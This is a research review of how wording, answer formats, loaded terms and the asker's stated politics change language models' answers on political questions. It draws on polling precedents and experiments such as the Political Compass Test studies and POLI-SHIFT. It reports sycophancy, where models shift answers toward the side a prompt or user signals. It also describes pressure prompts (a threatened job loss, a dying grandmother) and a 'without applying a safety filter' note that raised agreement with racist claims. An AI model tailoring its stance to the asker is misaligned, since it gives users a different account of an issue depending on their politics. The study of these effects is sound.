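# How Prompt Structure and Framing Change Language-Model Answers on Political Topics

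## Prompts, political framing and how answers are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to text. People ask these chatbots about immigration, abortion, wars and elections. The answers depend partly on how a question is asked. They can change if the prompt uses a different word for the same group of people, lists answer options or mentions the asker's party. Researchers in computer science and political science have been measuring such changes for several years. One reason is that findings about a model's politics often rest on a single way of asking. Another is that people with opposing politics tend to word their questions differently, so a model whose answers follow the wording may give each side its own account of the same issue.

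The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, background and the question. A stance is the position an answer expresses on an issue, which can be for, against or neutral. A model's default stance is the one it expresses in reply to a neutral prompt that doesn't ask it to take a stance.

### How a prompt turns into an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the prompt as everything the model can "see" while it generates the answer. Replacing "undocumented" with "illegal" in the prompt changes the input to every later step, so the probabilities will nearly always change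 a little. Experiments are needed to show whether they change enough to turn a yes into a no.

Users often see only part of the prompt. The system prompt, which contains the service operator's standing instructions, comes before their question, and some services also insert notes about the user from memory. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer election questions, imitated this by placing the line "The user identifies as a Republican." in a message hidden from the user, just before the question. On a service like that, the full prompt may not be neutral even if the user's question is.

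How a model responds to its input depends on its training. It first learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Writers who say "illegal immigrants" tend to favour different policies from writers who say "undocumented immigrants", and a model that has learned to continue both kinds of text may carry the association into its answers. The next stage is instruction tuning, which Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe as further training on examples of desirable outputs, many written by people. The last stage uses human preferences. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would pick, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the first model further.

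Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, therefore think it plausible that preference training reinforces sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to what the user seems to believe or want to hear. This is still a conjecture for political answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on politically loaded wording. They note that attributing an effect to one stage of training would require comparing versions of the same model from successive points in its training. Like most researchers in this field, they tested only finished models.

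### Structure and framing

Prompt structure is how a prompt is organised, including the answer format, the order of the parts, any examples, and any steps the model must follow. Asking for a yes or no answer, for instance, changes the structure. Framing is wording or assumptions that present an issue from one side while asking about the same matter, so switching from "undocumented" to "illegal" changes the framing.

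A new format can change what an answer measures as well as its content, and mixing these effects spoils an experiment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) therefore counts two prompts as variants only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Under this rule, researchers testing a format or a demand for step-by-step reasoning should treat it as a separate factor.

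Political scientists distinguish equivalency frames, which describe the same facts in logically equivalent words, from issue frames, which stress some considerations over others. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) opens with the standard example of an equivalency frame, in which the same programme is described either as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or as letting 400 of them die for certain. Most political wording is less clearly equivalent. For example, "illegal" and "undocumented" refer to the same people but characterise them differently.

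Framing within a question also differs from social pressure around it (*FramingQA*, 2026). A model may accept a false assumption built into a question and reason from it even when nobody's approval is at stake, whereas sycophancy is a response to the person asking. The two need different tests and appear as separate rows in the example below.

### One question in seven versions

| Version | Prompt | Should a good answer change? |
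|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Should the United States let immigrants who live there without legal status apply for citizenship? | This is the baseline. |
| Trivially reworded | Should immigrants who live in the United States without legal status be able to apply for citizenship? | No. |
| Forced choice | The neutral question, then: "Reply with one word, yes or no." | In form only. |
| Loaded term | Should the United States let illegal immigrants who live there apply for citizenship? | Not in stance. It may remark on the term. |
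| One-sided premise | Given that immigrants without legal status push down wages, should the United States let them apply for citizenship? | It should examine the premise, and should move only as far as the evidence for the premise warrants. |
| Asker's party | "I'm a Republican." Then the neutral question. | Not in facts or stance. Emphasis may differ. |
| Background added | "The bill under debate requires ten years' residence, paid taxes and a background check." Then the neutral question. | Yes, where the background bears on the issue. |

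Even the questions in the neutral row are only approximately neutral. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took them from national election surveys, reasoning sensibly that survey professionals had already tried to keep partisan wording out.

Forced-choice answers, where the model must pick a listed option, are hard to judge. In open text, the model can lay out both sides in its own words without choosing one. A one-word format prevents this, so a "yes" may indicate a mild leaning or not much at all. A fair test is whether the "yes" contradicts a clear "no" in the open text.

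How far an answer should vary with the asker's party is also contestable. A reply to a Republican might reasonably spend longer on border enforcement if the reader is likely to raise it, but it shouldn't give a different verdict on the bill or different wage figures. How much tailoring is acceptable depends on the standard of neutrality one adopts.

Added background, unlike the other changes to a prompt, should change the answer. The conditions in the last row address common objections to legalisation, and an answer that ignores them has missed relevant information. A poll by Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, shows how easily added background is confused with framing. In a sample of 1,035 American adults, 45% favoured "amnesty" for people who entered illegally, while 76% favoured a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants. Morris attributes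 the gap entirely to wording. But only the second question specified ten years' residence, taxes paid and a background check, so some respondents were presumably reacting to a different policy.

### The human precedents

Pollsters faced both problems long before chatbots existed. *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"* (Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes, 2013) reports a 2007 online survey experiment with 2,188 respondents that randomly varied the label for immigrants and, separately, the description of the immigration policy. The choice between "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized" made a negligible difference overall, but replacing "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" with "amnesty" moved average opinion by 17% of the whole scale. The usual explanation is that wording affects which considerations come to mind as people form an answer. However, *Null effects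 of framing welcoming ordinances* reports an experiment on a local immigration policy, with residents of the county around Chicago, in which the frames made no detectable difference.

Wording may also change the opinions people report without changing what they think. Rossell Hayes (2025), in *What do Americans think about immigrants?*, describes a YouGov experiment in which 20% of respondents expressed a favourable opinion of "illegal immigrants" and 13% of "undocumented immigrants". This is the reverse of what campaigners against the word "illegal" would predict. YouGov then asked other respondents only how many groups on a list they viewed favourably, which hides their answer about any one group. With this method, the gap between the labels shrank to a statistically insignificant two points.

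The other precedent is interviewer effects, in which respondents answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Pew Research Center's *Many poll respondents guess wrong on their interviewer’s race or ethnicity* (2017) analyses a 2016 telephone survey. Among Black respondents who had heard of Black Lives Matter, 58% of those who thought their interviewer was Black strongly supported the movement, compared with 44% of those who thought the interviewer was white. Respondents' guesses were not randomly assigned, so the interviewer's perceived race may not explain the whole 14-point gap. A review, *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010), finds such effects most likely when questions concern social groups or sensitive behaviour. Törnberg and Schimmel apply the idea to models by keeping the question fixed and changing only a sentence about the asker.

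These precedents suggest which effects to look for in models, but they are a poor guide to how large those effects will be. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares how human and simulated respondents react to four news frames. The effects averaged 0.10 standard deviations in humans and 0.64 when a Qwen model played the respondents from demographic descriptions.

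### From an answer to a number

In a forced-choice format, the selected option is the score, so much of the early work used questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 political statements. To score open text, researchers mostly use a model judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three judges rate each answer on a five-point scale without knowing which model wrote it or which version of the question it answered, and they kept the median. On a check sample of 200 answers, the median correlated with human ratings at 0.85 and fell on the same side of the issue as those ratings 80.5% of the time. This agreement is good enough for averages over many answers but rather unreliable for any single answer.

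The choice of judge can affect scores more than the wording of its instructions. Messing broke down the uncertainty in a safety benchmark's average score and found that differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of the scoring prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. A study that uses only one judge cannot measure how much scores vary between judges.

### The noise floor

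A model may answer the same prompt differently each time because the software draws each token at random from the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, the way hardware batches and parallelises the arithmetic can alter the output, as Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*.

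The noise floor is how much a model's answers differ when the prompt stays the same, and it varies by model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs of one prompt at a low temperature, scored with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both survey items, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other.

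A study that runs each version once cannot separate this noise from the effect of the wording. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity with one run per variant, accordingly calls its own estimate an upper bound. The remedy is to repeat every version and subtract:

$$\text{effect of the change} = D_{\text{between versions}} - D_{\text{between repeats}}$$

Here $D$ is the share of answer pairs that disagree. Suppose a model answers the neutral immigration question ten times, with eight in favour and two against. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of them disagree, so the noise floor is 36%. Suppose the trivially reworded version also yields eight in favour and two against. If each neutral answer is paired with each reworded one, 32 of the 100 pairs disagree. A researcher who ran each version once would have had a 32% chance of recording a flip, and might have reported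 that the model was fragile. Subtracting the noise floor gives 32 − 36 = −4 points, which with samples this small means no effect.

Suppose the loaded term instead yields two in favour and eight against. Its own repeats disagree just as often, 36% of the time, but now 68 of the 100 cross-pairs disagree, and 68 − 36 leaves an effect of 32 points. (If one version is noisier than the other, the figure to subtract is the average of the two noise floors.)

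More questions don't cure a shortage of wordings. In a simplified form of Messing's model, leaving out interactions, the variance of an average score over $N$ questions, $V$ wordings and $R$ repeats is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{N V R}$$

The middle term does not depend on $N$, so asking a thousand questions in one wording does not reduce it. The published margin of error still gets narrower, which makes it more misleading.

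### Random change and directional shift

A disagreement rate measures how often a model's stance changes, but not in which direction. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, each in a neutral and a loaded version, and its stance changes beyond the noise on six of them. The disagreement rate is 30% regardless of which way those stances move. If three move towards the side the loaded wording signals and three move away, the model is erratic, and users of either persuasion get much the same mixture of answers. If all six move towards the signalled side, the shift is directional.

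To measure the direction of a framing effect, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues write each question in two opposed versions and take the difference in mean stance, $F = \bar{Y}_{\text{pro}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{anti}}$, on a five-point scale where higher means closer to the side labelled "pro". Means of 3.9 and 3.1 would give $F = 0.8$. Random variation tends to cancel in a signed average, so there is no need to subtract a noise floor, but repeated runs show how precise the average is. Interpreting $F$ still requires a comparison with the neutral question, because the same 0.8 could come from both versions shifting answers equally in opposite directions or from only one version shifting them.

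### Three senses of coherence

Coherence across rewordings, which researchers also call paraphrase robustness, means giving the same answer when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. It can fail on individual questions but hold in aggregate. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched their vote on a motion when the researchers reordered clauses or substituted synonyms, but each model's overall ideological position stayed the same.

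A model is coherent across related questions when its stances on them are compatible. A model that supports both a path to citizenship and deporting everyone eligible for it is incoherent, even if it gives the same answers every time. Real cases are seldom this clear. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that in 19.9% of topic-and-country combinations, open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) agreed on average with both the pro-side and the anti-side statements. Some of this probably comes from a tendency to agree with statements in general. But statements from opposing sides can also be compatible. For example, someone can believe both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and that immigration lowers some wages. People contradict themselves too. By Morris's count, 51% of Americans in the poll did so on immigration.

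An answer is coherent when its parts fit together. An answer that lists three strong arguments for legalisation and one weak argument against it, then concludes against legalisation without explanation, is incoherent even if the model repeats it word for word every time.

A model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly coherent across rewordings but highly incoherent across related questions. It would also still answer "yes" when the seventh version included the terms of the bill, so a high coherence score should be accompanied by a test of whether the answer changes when it should.

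## Questionnaires given in different wordings and formats

Early work on models' politics usually used the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz from 2001 designed for people. It has 62 one-sentence propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex, for example "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website scores the answers as weighted sums on two scales from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

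The Political Compass quiz is convenient because its website does the scoring and plots the result on a chart where the publishers also place politicians. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 articles that had used the quiz on language models by February 2024. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

The Political Compass Test has problems even in its original wording. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that its makers published little about how they developed or tested it, and that some propositions are loaded or irrelevant ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the hidden scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. By their reconstruction,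 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting "predator multinationals", affects neither. Random answers average out to the centre of the chart, so a model that can't follow the questions looks moderate. A model that always picks the first listed option, regardless of content, ends up 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis.

### Making a model choose

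Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 articles used prompts meant to force a choice, such as "please choose one of the following". Only three articles tested any change to the prompt beyond repeating it.

Röttger and colleagues then gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to choose one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer (a single listed option). One version of GPT-3.5 gave only one valid answer. The most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, gave valid answers 75.8% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion and 63 included arguments for both sides. Only 6 were plain refusals. The models usually responded with a kind of neutrality that the quiz doesn't offer as an option, so the side they take when forced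 to choose is weak evidence about their default stance.

The next experiment increased the pressure in four steps. The mildest prompt ended "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers, while at least 80.6% of the GPT-3.5 models' answers were valid. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The experiment measured whether models chose a side, not which side they chose. But the forcing prompt partly determines which models and propositions get a score, and many of the earlier articles had not published their forcing prompts.

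### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

For the paraphrase test, Röttger and colleagues kept the propositions and answer options fixed and varied the opening question, for instance by replacing "opinion" with "view" in "What is your opinion on the following proposition". They tried ten such openings on the two models that had complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

When the prompt asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions, its position on the chart was (−1.5, −1.9). When the prompt told it to "state" its opinion, the position was (−3.2, −4.4). The distance between them is

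$$\sqrt{(-3.2+1.5)^2+(-4.4+1.9)^2}=\sqrt{1.7^2+2.5^2}\approx 3.0$$

points, on a chart 20 points wide. That is further than the website's own gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Yet both positions are in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, as were all of the model's other results. Röttger and colleagues also express the change as a percentage, 117% more left-leaning, which sounds more dramatic than it is because the starting point was close to zero.

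Individual answers were less steady. GPT-3.5 agreed under at least one opening and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

These are worst-case figures. The 3.0-point gap is between the two most distant of ten results, and a proposition counts among the 23 if just one wording produced a different answer. Every prompt also included the line about the user losing their job, and the researchers tested only two models, both now long superseded, at temperature zero. The test achieved its purpose of discrediting conclusions drawn from one wording of the quiz, but its figures are a poor estimate of how much an ordinary rewording changes a typical answer.

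### The same propositions in open text

People seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so in the last experiment the same two models wrote texts such as blog posts, opinion pieces and podcast contributions. GPT-4 judged whether each text agreed or disagreed with the proposition, and its judgments matched human labels on at least 99% of a 200-text sample. GPT-3.5 on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in open text, and neither model did the reverse on any proposition.

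Röttger and colleagues report that the open texts were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian than the quiz answers. But every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so the political direction may only reflect which propositions the models had agreed with in the quiz. A tendency to agree in the quiz format, or to object in an essay, would produce the same pattern. The open-text prompts also required "a clear stance", so the models still had to take a side. The experiment shows that the format can reverse a stance, but not which format, if either, is closer to a default.

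Open-text answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Across the ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make "local" claims about a model's opinions, tied to a particular use, and should test those claims under many prompts.

### Broader tests of wording

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) replaced the quiz with 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites, which match voters to parties, in seven European countries. They varied the wording of the statements, the instructions, and the wording and order of the answer options, and sampled 30 replies to each prompt. They counted a statement as evidence of a model's politics only if the model's stance on it passed every test. Larger models passed more often. On the statements that passed,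 they leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order, and had no consistent preference on migration. A single overall score would have hidden these differences between topics.

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, used the Political Compass Test to collect 156,000 answers from six models under 420 prompt variations. They found that models repeatedly gave similar justifications even where the stances differed, so a model's arguments can be more stable than the answers it selects.

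Faulborn and colleagues changed the questionnaire itself, combining the quiz with political items from the World Values Survey, an academic survey with documented methods, for 89 statements in all. They used each statement in its original form, a reworded form and a politically reversed form, and gave each form ten different openings. With 11 models and three repeats, this produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in open text. To score a model, they took the share of left-wing statements it agreed with minus the share it disagreed with, subtracted the same figure for right-wing statements, and halved the result. A model that agrees with every statement therefore scores zero and is not counted as leaning either way.

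By this measure no model was clearly right-wing, and GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the survey items. The effect of wording depended heavily on training. Before instruction tuning, Llama 2 7B scored moderately left with "Give your opinion" and strongly right with "Please respond". The tuned models varied less with wording, except for GPT-3.5. However, the researchers discarded about a third of the answers because their stance classifier had low confidence in them, and hedged answers were probably overrepresented in that third.

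The most thorough test of the quiz itself is by Debevc and colleagues, who gave it to eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), introductory text, instruction, option order and answer labels, and ran each model at three levels of numerical compression, which developers use to reduce the computing resources models need. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option rather than sampling answers. Compression made the least difference. Language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the phrasing of the instruction and the answer format also had substantial effects. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues similarly report in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that settings such as temperature barely change a model's score, while the phrasing of the prompt can change it significantly.

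Debevc and colleagues also had models write a free answer first and then pick the matching option. Ordinary chat answers came out 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than direct multiple choice, differences too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, the gaps grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt combinations per model matched exactly, so the sizes are rough. A better-matched comparison, between Qwen models with and without reasoning, found that reasoning cut the spread of social scores across prompts by nearly half and moved economic scores 0.33 points to the left. More repeatable answers, then, were not just sharper estimates of the same position. (The two modes also used different sampling settings, which may account for some of this.)

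### Evidence that the lean holds

Other researchers have reworded prompts and come away reassured. Several of them measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two sets of answers would have by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 40 questions under two wordings, supporting 20 proposals and opposing 20 each time, and gives the same answer to 34 of them. Observed agreement is 85%. Two unrelated sets of answers with this even split would match half the time, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7.

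In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer 92 policy questions from a large American election survey. They first used the prompt "Pretend you are a U.S. voter", then replaced "pretend" with "imagine", "state" or "indicate". Agreement with answers to the original wording averaged a kappa of about 0.7, and it was about the same when they dropped the pretence altogether. When they asked models to answer "as an LLM", several declined to take positions, but kappa stayed above 0.6 among those that mostly still answered.

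Aldahoul and colleagues call the recovered positions "essentially invariant" to the verb. That description fits a model's overall position but overstates the stability of its individual answers, since a kappa of 0.7 can mean that roughly one answer in seven changed, as in the example. Little of the change is likely to be noise, because a related measure of agreement was typically above 0.95 when they repeated identical prompts. The averages also cover only the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half the questions under every wording, so they leave out the models most likely to avoid a stance because of how a prompt is worded.

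*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* asked models to vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, using only the operative clauses because the preambles argue for the motion. Overall positions held when the voting instruction, but not the motions, was reworded for the Dutch and Norwegian sets. GPT-3.5 was highly stable here, whereas it produced 23 contradictions on the Political Compass Test. Perhaps a specific proposal gives a model more information than a slogan does, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

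In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of stability. They gave three political quizzes to seven models, using ten prompt openings derived from those of Röttger and colleagues. The model explained between 90% and 98% of the variance in scores, depending on the scale, and the opening explained less than 2%.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks. The share of variance attributed to the opening depends on how far apart the models are. If their economic scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 0.5% that the opening explained on the Political Compass economic scale would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. That 0.5% also counts only movement common to all seven models. If an opening pushes one model left and another right, the effect falls into the unexplained remainder, along with random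 noise. On every scale that Sakhawat and colleagues list, the remainder is at least four times the share attributed to the opening. Their result supports ranking these models by their scores, but it provides much less evidence about whether any one model's answers are stable.

Sakhawat and colleagues also did not reword the propositions, arguing that changing an item in a standardised questionnaire would require validating it again. That is a sound rule for a validated questionnaire. But if Faulborn and colleagues are right that little is known about how the Political Compass Test was developed, the test has little validity for rewording to damage.

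Smaller checks gave similar results. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports only minor numerical fluctuations between prompt variants. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five configurations of recent Mistral, Gemini and Claude chatbots through their ordinary interfaces. He asked each to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two different chatbots gave scores of opposite sign in only 4.3% of comparisons. Identical prompts on the same day produced scores 0.27 to 0.55 points apart on average, and the gap was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger from one day to the next. Vasilyev attributes most of that increase to daily changes in the order of the list. But he never reworded the questions, and since all 40 actions shared one prompt, a chatbot's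 earlier judgements could have influenced later ones.

A political lean that persists when questions are reworded may also reflect something else the prompts share. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that a standard questionnaire itself leads a model to infer a certain kind of asker, and replacing one verb with another would not change that inference.

### How answers flip beneath a steady lean

A questionnaire score is an average, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. For example, a model might always give the left-wing answer to 30 of 60 propositions and the right-wing answer to 10, with the other 20 being toss-ups that any change of wording can tip either way. Under a typical wording, the model would give about 40 left-wing answers, and the total would nearly always fall between 36 and 44. A researcher would rightly report a stable left lean, but the answers under any two wordings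 would differ on about 10 propositions. Across ten wordings, the model would contradict itself at least once on practically all 20 toss-ups, a third of the questionnaire, which is close to the share for GPT-3.5.

There is some evidence that real models work like this. In the parliamentary tests, the GPT models gave nearly all the probability to one vote and rarely switched, while smaller models were less certain and switched more. Debevc and colleagues found that across all the prompt combinations, only 71% of economic answers were left-leaning even in the largest Gemma model, compared with 50%, or chance, in the smallest. The smallest model often chose "strongly" agree or disagree, but these answers cancelled out and made it look centrist.

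At temperature zero, a model always prints its likeliest option. If it gives one option 51% and another 49%, repeated runs will all return the first, which suggests complete confidence. A trivial rewording can then reverse the balance and change the answer. Debevc and colleagues write that picking the likeliest option "hides uncertainty inside prompt dependence". The flips that Röttger and colleagues counted at temperature zero may therefore include many near-ties.

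Chance may explain even the 3.0-point move on the chart. A rough calculation from the reconstructed scoring weights suggests that if GPT-3.5 had guessed on 23 of the 62 propositions and answered the rest consistently, the two most distant of ten results would typically be nearly four points apart. Real toss-ups are rarely pure guesses, so this doesn't prove that the movement was random. But a 3.0-point shift isn't evidence that one opening makes the model's answers more left-wing than another does.

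Shifts in individual answers don't cancel out when a change of prompt pushes many of them the same way. Debevc and colleagues included an introductory note telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, the note moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. The note was an instruction to go along with the statements rather than a paraphrase, and agreement rose both for claims of racial superiority and for astrology.

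### Negated statements

Most rewordings of a statement arguably change its meaning slightly, which could justify a different answer. Negating the statement avoids much of this problem because the correct change in the answer is known in advance. A model that agrees with "the government should raise this tax" must disagree with "the government should not raise this tax."

Ceron and colleagues included this in their reliability test. For each policy statement, they wrote one opposite containing "not" and another that reversed a key word, and a model had to reverse its answer to pass. There was an early sign that models may handle negation unreliably in one of the 12 articles reviewed by Röttger and colleagues. In that article, Hartmann and colleagues tried a negated version of the Political Compass Test, and GPT-3.5 scored substantially closer to the centre. A model that only partly accounts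 for the "not" would produce that result, because its answers to the two versions would pull the score in opposite directions.

The fullest recent test uses moral dilemmas, some close to public policy, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each worded as both "They should" and "They should not", with 30 samples of each wording. They counted agreeing with "They should" or disagreeing with "They should not" as endorsing the action, so a consistent model would score the same on both. Four small open-weight models endorsed the action 24% of the time with the "They should" wording and 77% with "They should not".

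In raw answers, those figures mean that the small models mostly disagreed whatever the statement proposed. They rejected the "should" form 76% of the time and the "should not" form 77% of the time. It is coherent to reject both forms if the action is allowed but not required, but human coders found that judgement stated explicitly in only 1 of 198 replies.

The coders found that the forced-choice agree-or-disagree format overstated genuine endorsement by 38%, partly because it recorded hedges and abstentions as definite answers. In 13% of the replies they coded, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision. Commercial models' answers were mostly more stable, though several models still shifted substantially. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make answers more stable, but step-by-step reasoning did. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to changes in form than the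 non-reasoning version.

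## Experiments with loaded terms, premises and arguments

Most rewordings in the questionnaire studies favour neither side, so they can't show whether a model's answers change with the asker's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested this on a large scale with their POLI-SHIFT dataset.

The hypotheses and analysis plan were registered publicly before data collection. The hypotheses were that loaded terms, one-sided premises and details about the user would each move answers towards the side they signal, and that framing effects would be larger in open-text answers than in multiple-choice ones. The plan named six open-weight models, but the final study included seven, plus three closed-weight models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The ten topics included climate, abortion, immigration and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Some topics applied to only one or two of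 the three countries (gun control only to the United States, Brexit only to the United Kingdom), which left 23 combinations of topic and country.

### Three ways to signal a side

The baseline consisted of questions from the American, British and Australian election surveys, such as whether federal spending on the environment should rise, fall or stay the same. Each of the three treatments added a political signal.

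| Treatment | Pro-side version | Anti-side version |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms | Should the UK give military help to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion"? | Should the UK give military help to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation"? |
| Premise, multiple choice | "Immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits" | "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers" |
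| Premise, open text | How do immigrants pay in more than they receive? | "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" |
| User biography | A user who says he is liberal asks about military aid to Israel. | The same user says he is conservative and asks the same question. |

"Pro" and "anti" label the two sides of each topic, and the pro side is roughly the liberal one. A language model drafted the loaded terms and premises, and the researchers reviewed them. For each combination of topic and country, the researchers used five questions per side in each format and ran every prompt five times. In multiple choice, the models rated a statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In open text, they wrote answers of at most 50 words, which three model judges scored.

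### How far the stances moved

As before, the effect is the pro-side mean minus the anti-side mean, on a 1-to-5 scale where 3 is neutral. Across all ten models and both formats, the effect averaged 0.74 points for loaded terms and 1.14 points for premises.

An average effect doesn't show whether a model changed sides. If a model scores 4.40 on aid to "the Ukrainian government" and 3.66 on aid to "the Kiev regime", the effect is 0.74, but the model supports the aid both times. If the scores are 3.30 and 2.56, the effect is the same, but the model mildly supports the aid in the first answer and mildly opposes it in the second. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore also counted reversals, which are pairs of answers on opposite sides of 3. They did so only for loaded terms, because the opposing premises are not matched pairs.

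| | Loaded terms, multiple choice | Loaded terms, open text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, open text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect, seven open-weight models | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Mean effect, three closed models | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.22 |
| Reversals, open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | – | – |
| Reversals, closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | – | – |

Averaged over the two formats, loaded terms reversed the stance in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The closed models' average means little because they differ so much. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of pairs, about as often as a typical open-weight model, while the other two reversed on at most 0.9%. The researchers ran all three closed models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. These models might reverse less often with it on, since reasoning made answers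 steadier in Elkins and Chun's moral-dilemma experiment.

Answers shifted mainly in the expected direction. All 40 combinations of model, format and treatment showed a positive effect, and 38 remained statistically significant after a correction for the similarity of questions on the same topic. In open text, 7.2% of pairs across the ten models reversed in the expected direction and only 0.3% in the opposite one.

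Noise still matters for some individual models. Between repeats of the same multiple-choice prompt, Qwen 3.6 27B crossed the midpoint on 10.9% of the loaded-term questions, so a single reversal by Qwen is weak evidence that the wording changed its answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 never crossed the midpoint between repeats.

The same model can be swayed more easily in one test than in another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely responded to loaded terms in multiple choice (0.16 points), but its open-text answers moved 1.79 points with the premise, more than those of most of the open-weight models.

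### Differences by topic and format

Loaded terms had their largest effects on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01) and their smallest on immigration (0.28). The survey experiment by Merolla and colleagues also found that the choice between "illegal" and "undocumented" made little difference to people's answers, although immigration is the standard example of contested vocabulary. Little can be concluded from the ranking, however, because the terms differ in strength from topic to topic. For example, "unprovoked invasion" and "special military operation" differ more than most pairs of labels for migrants. The country made almost no difference.

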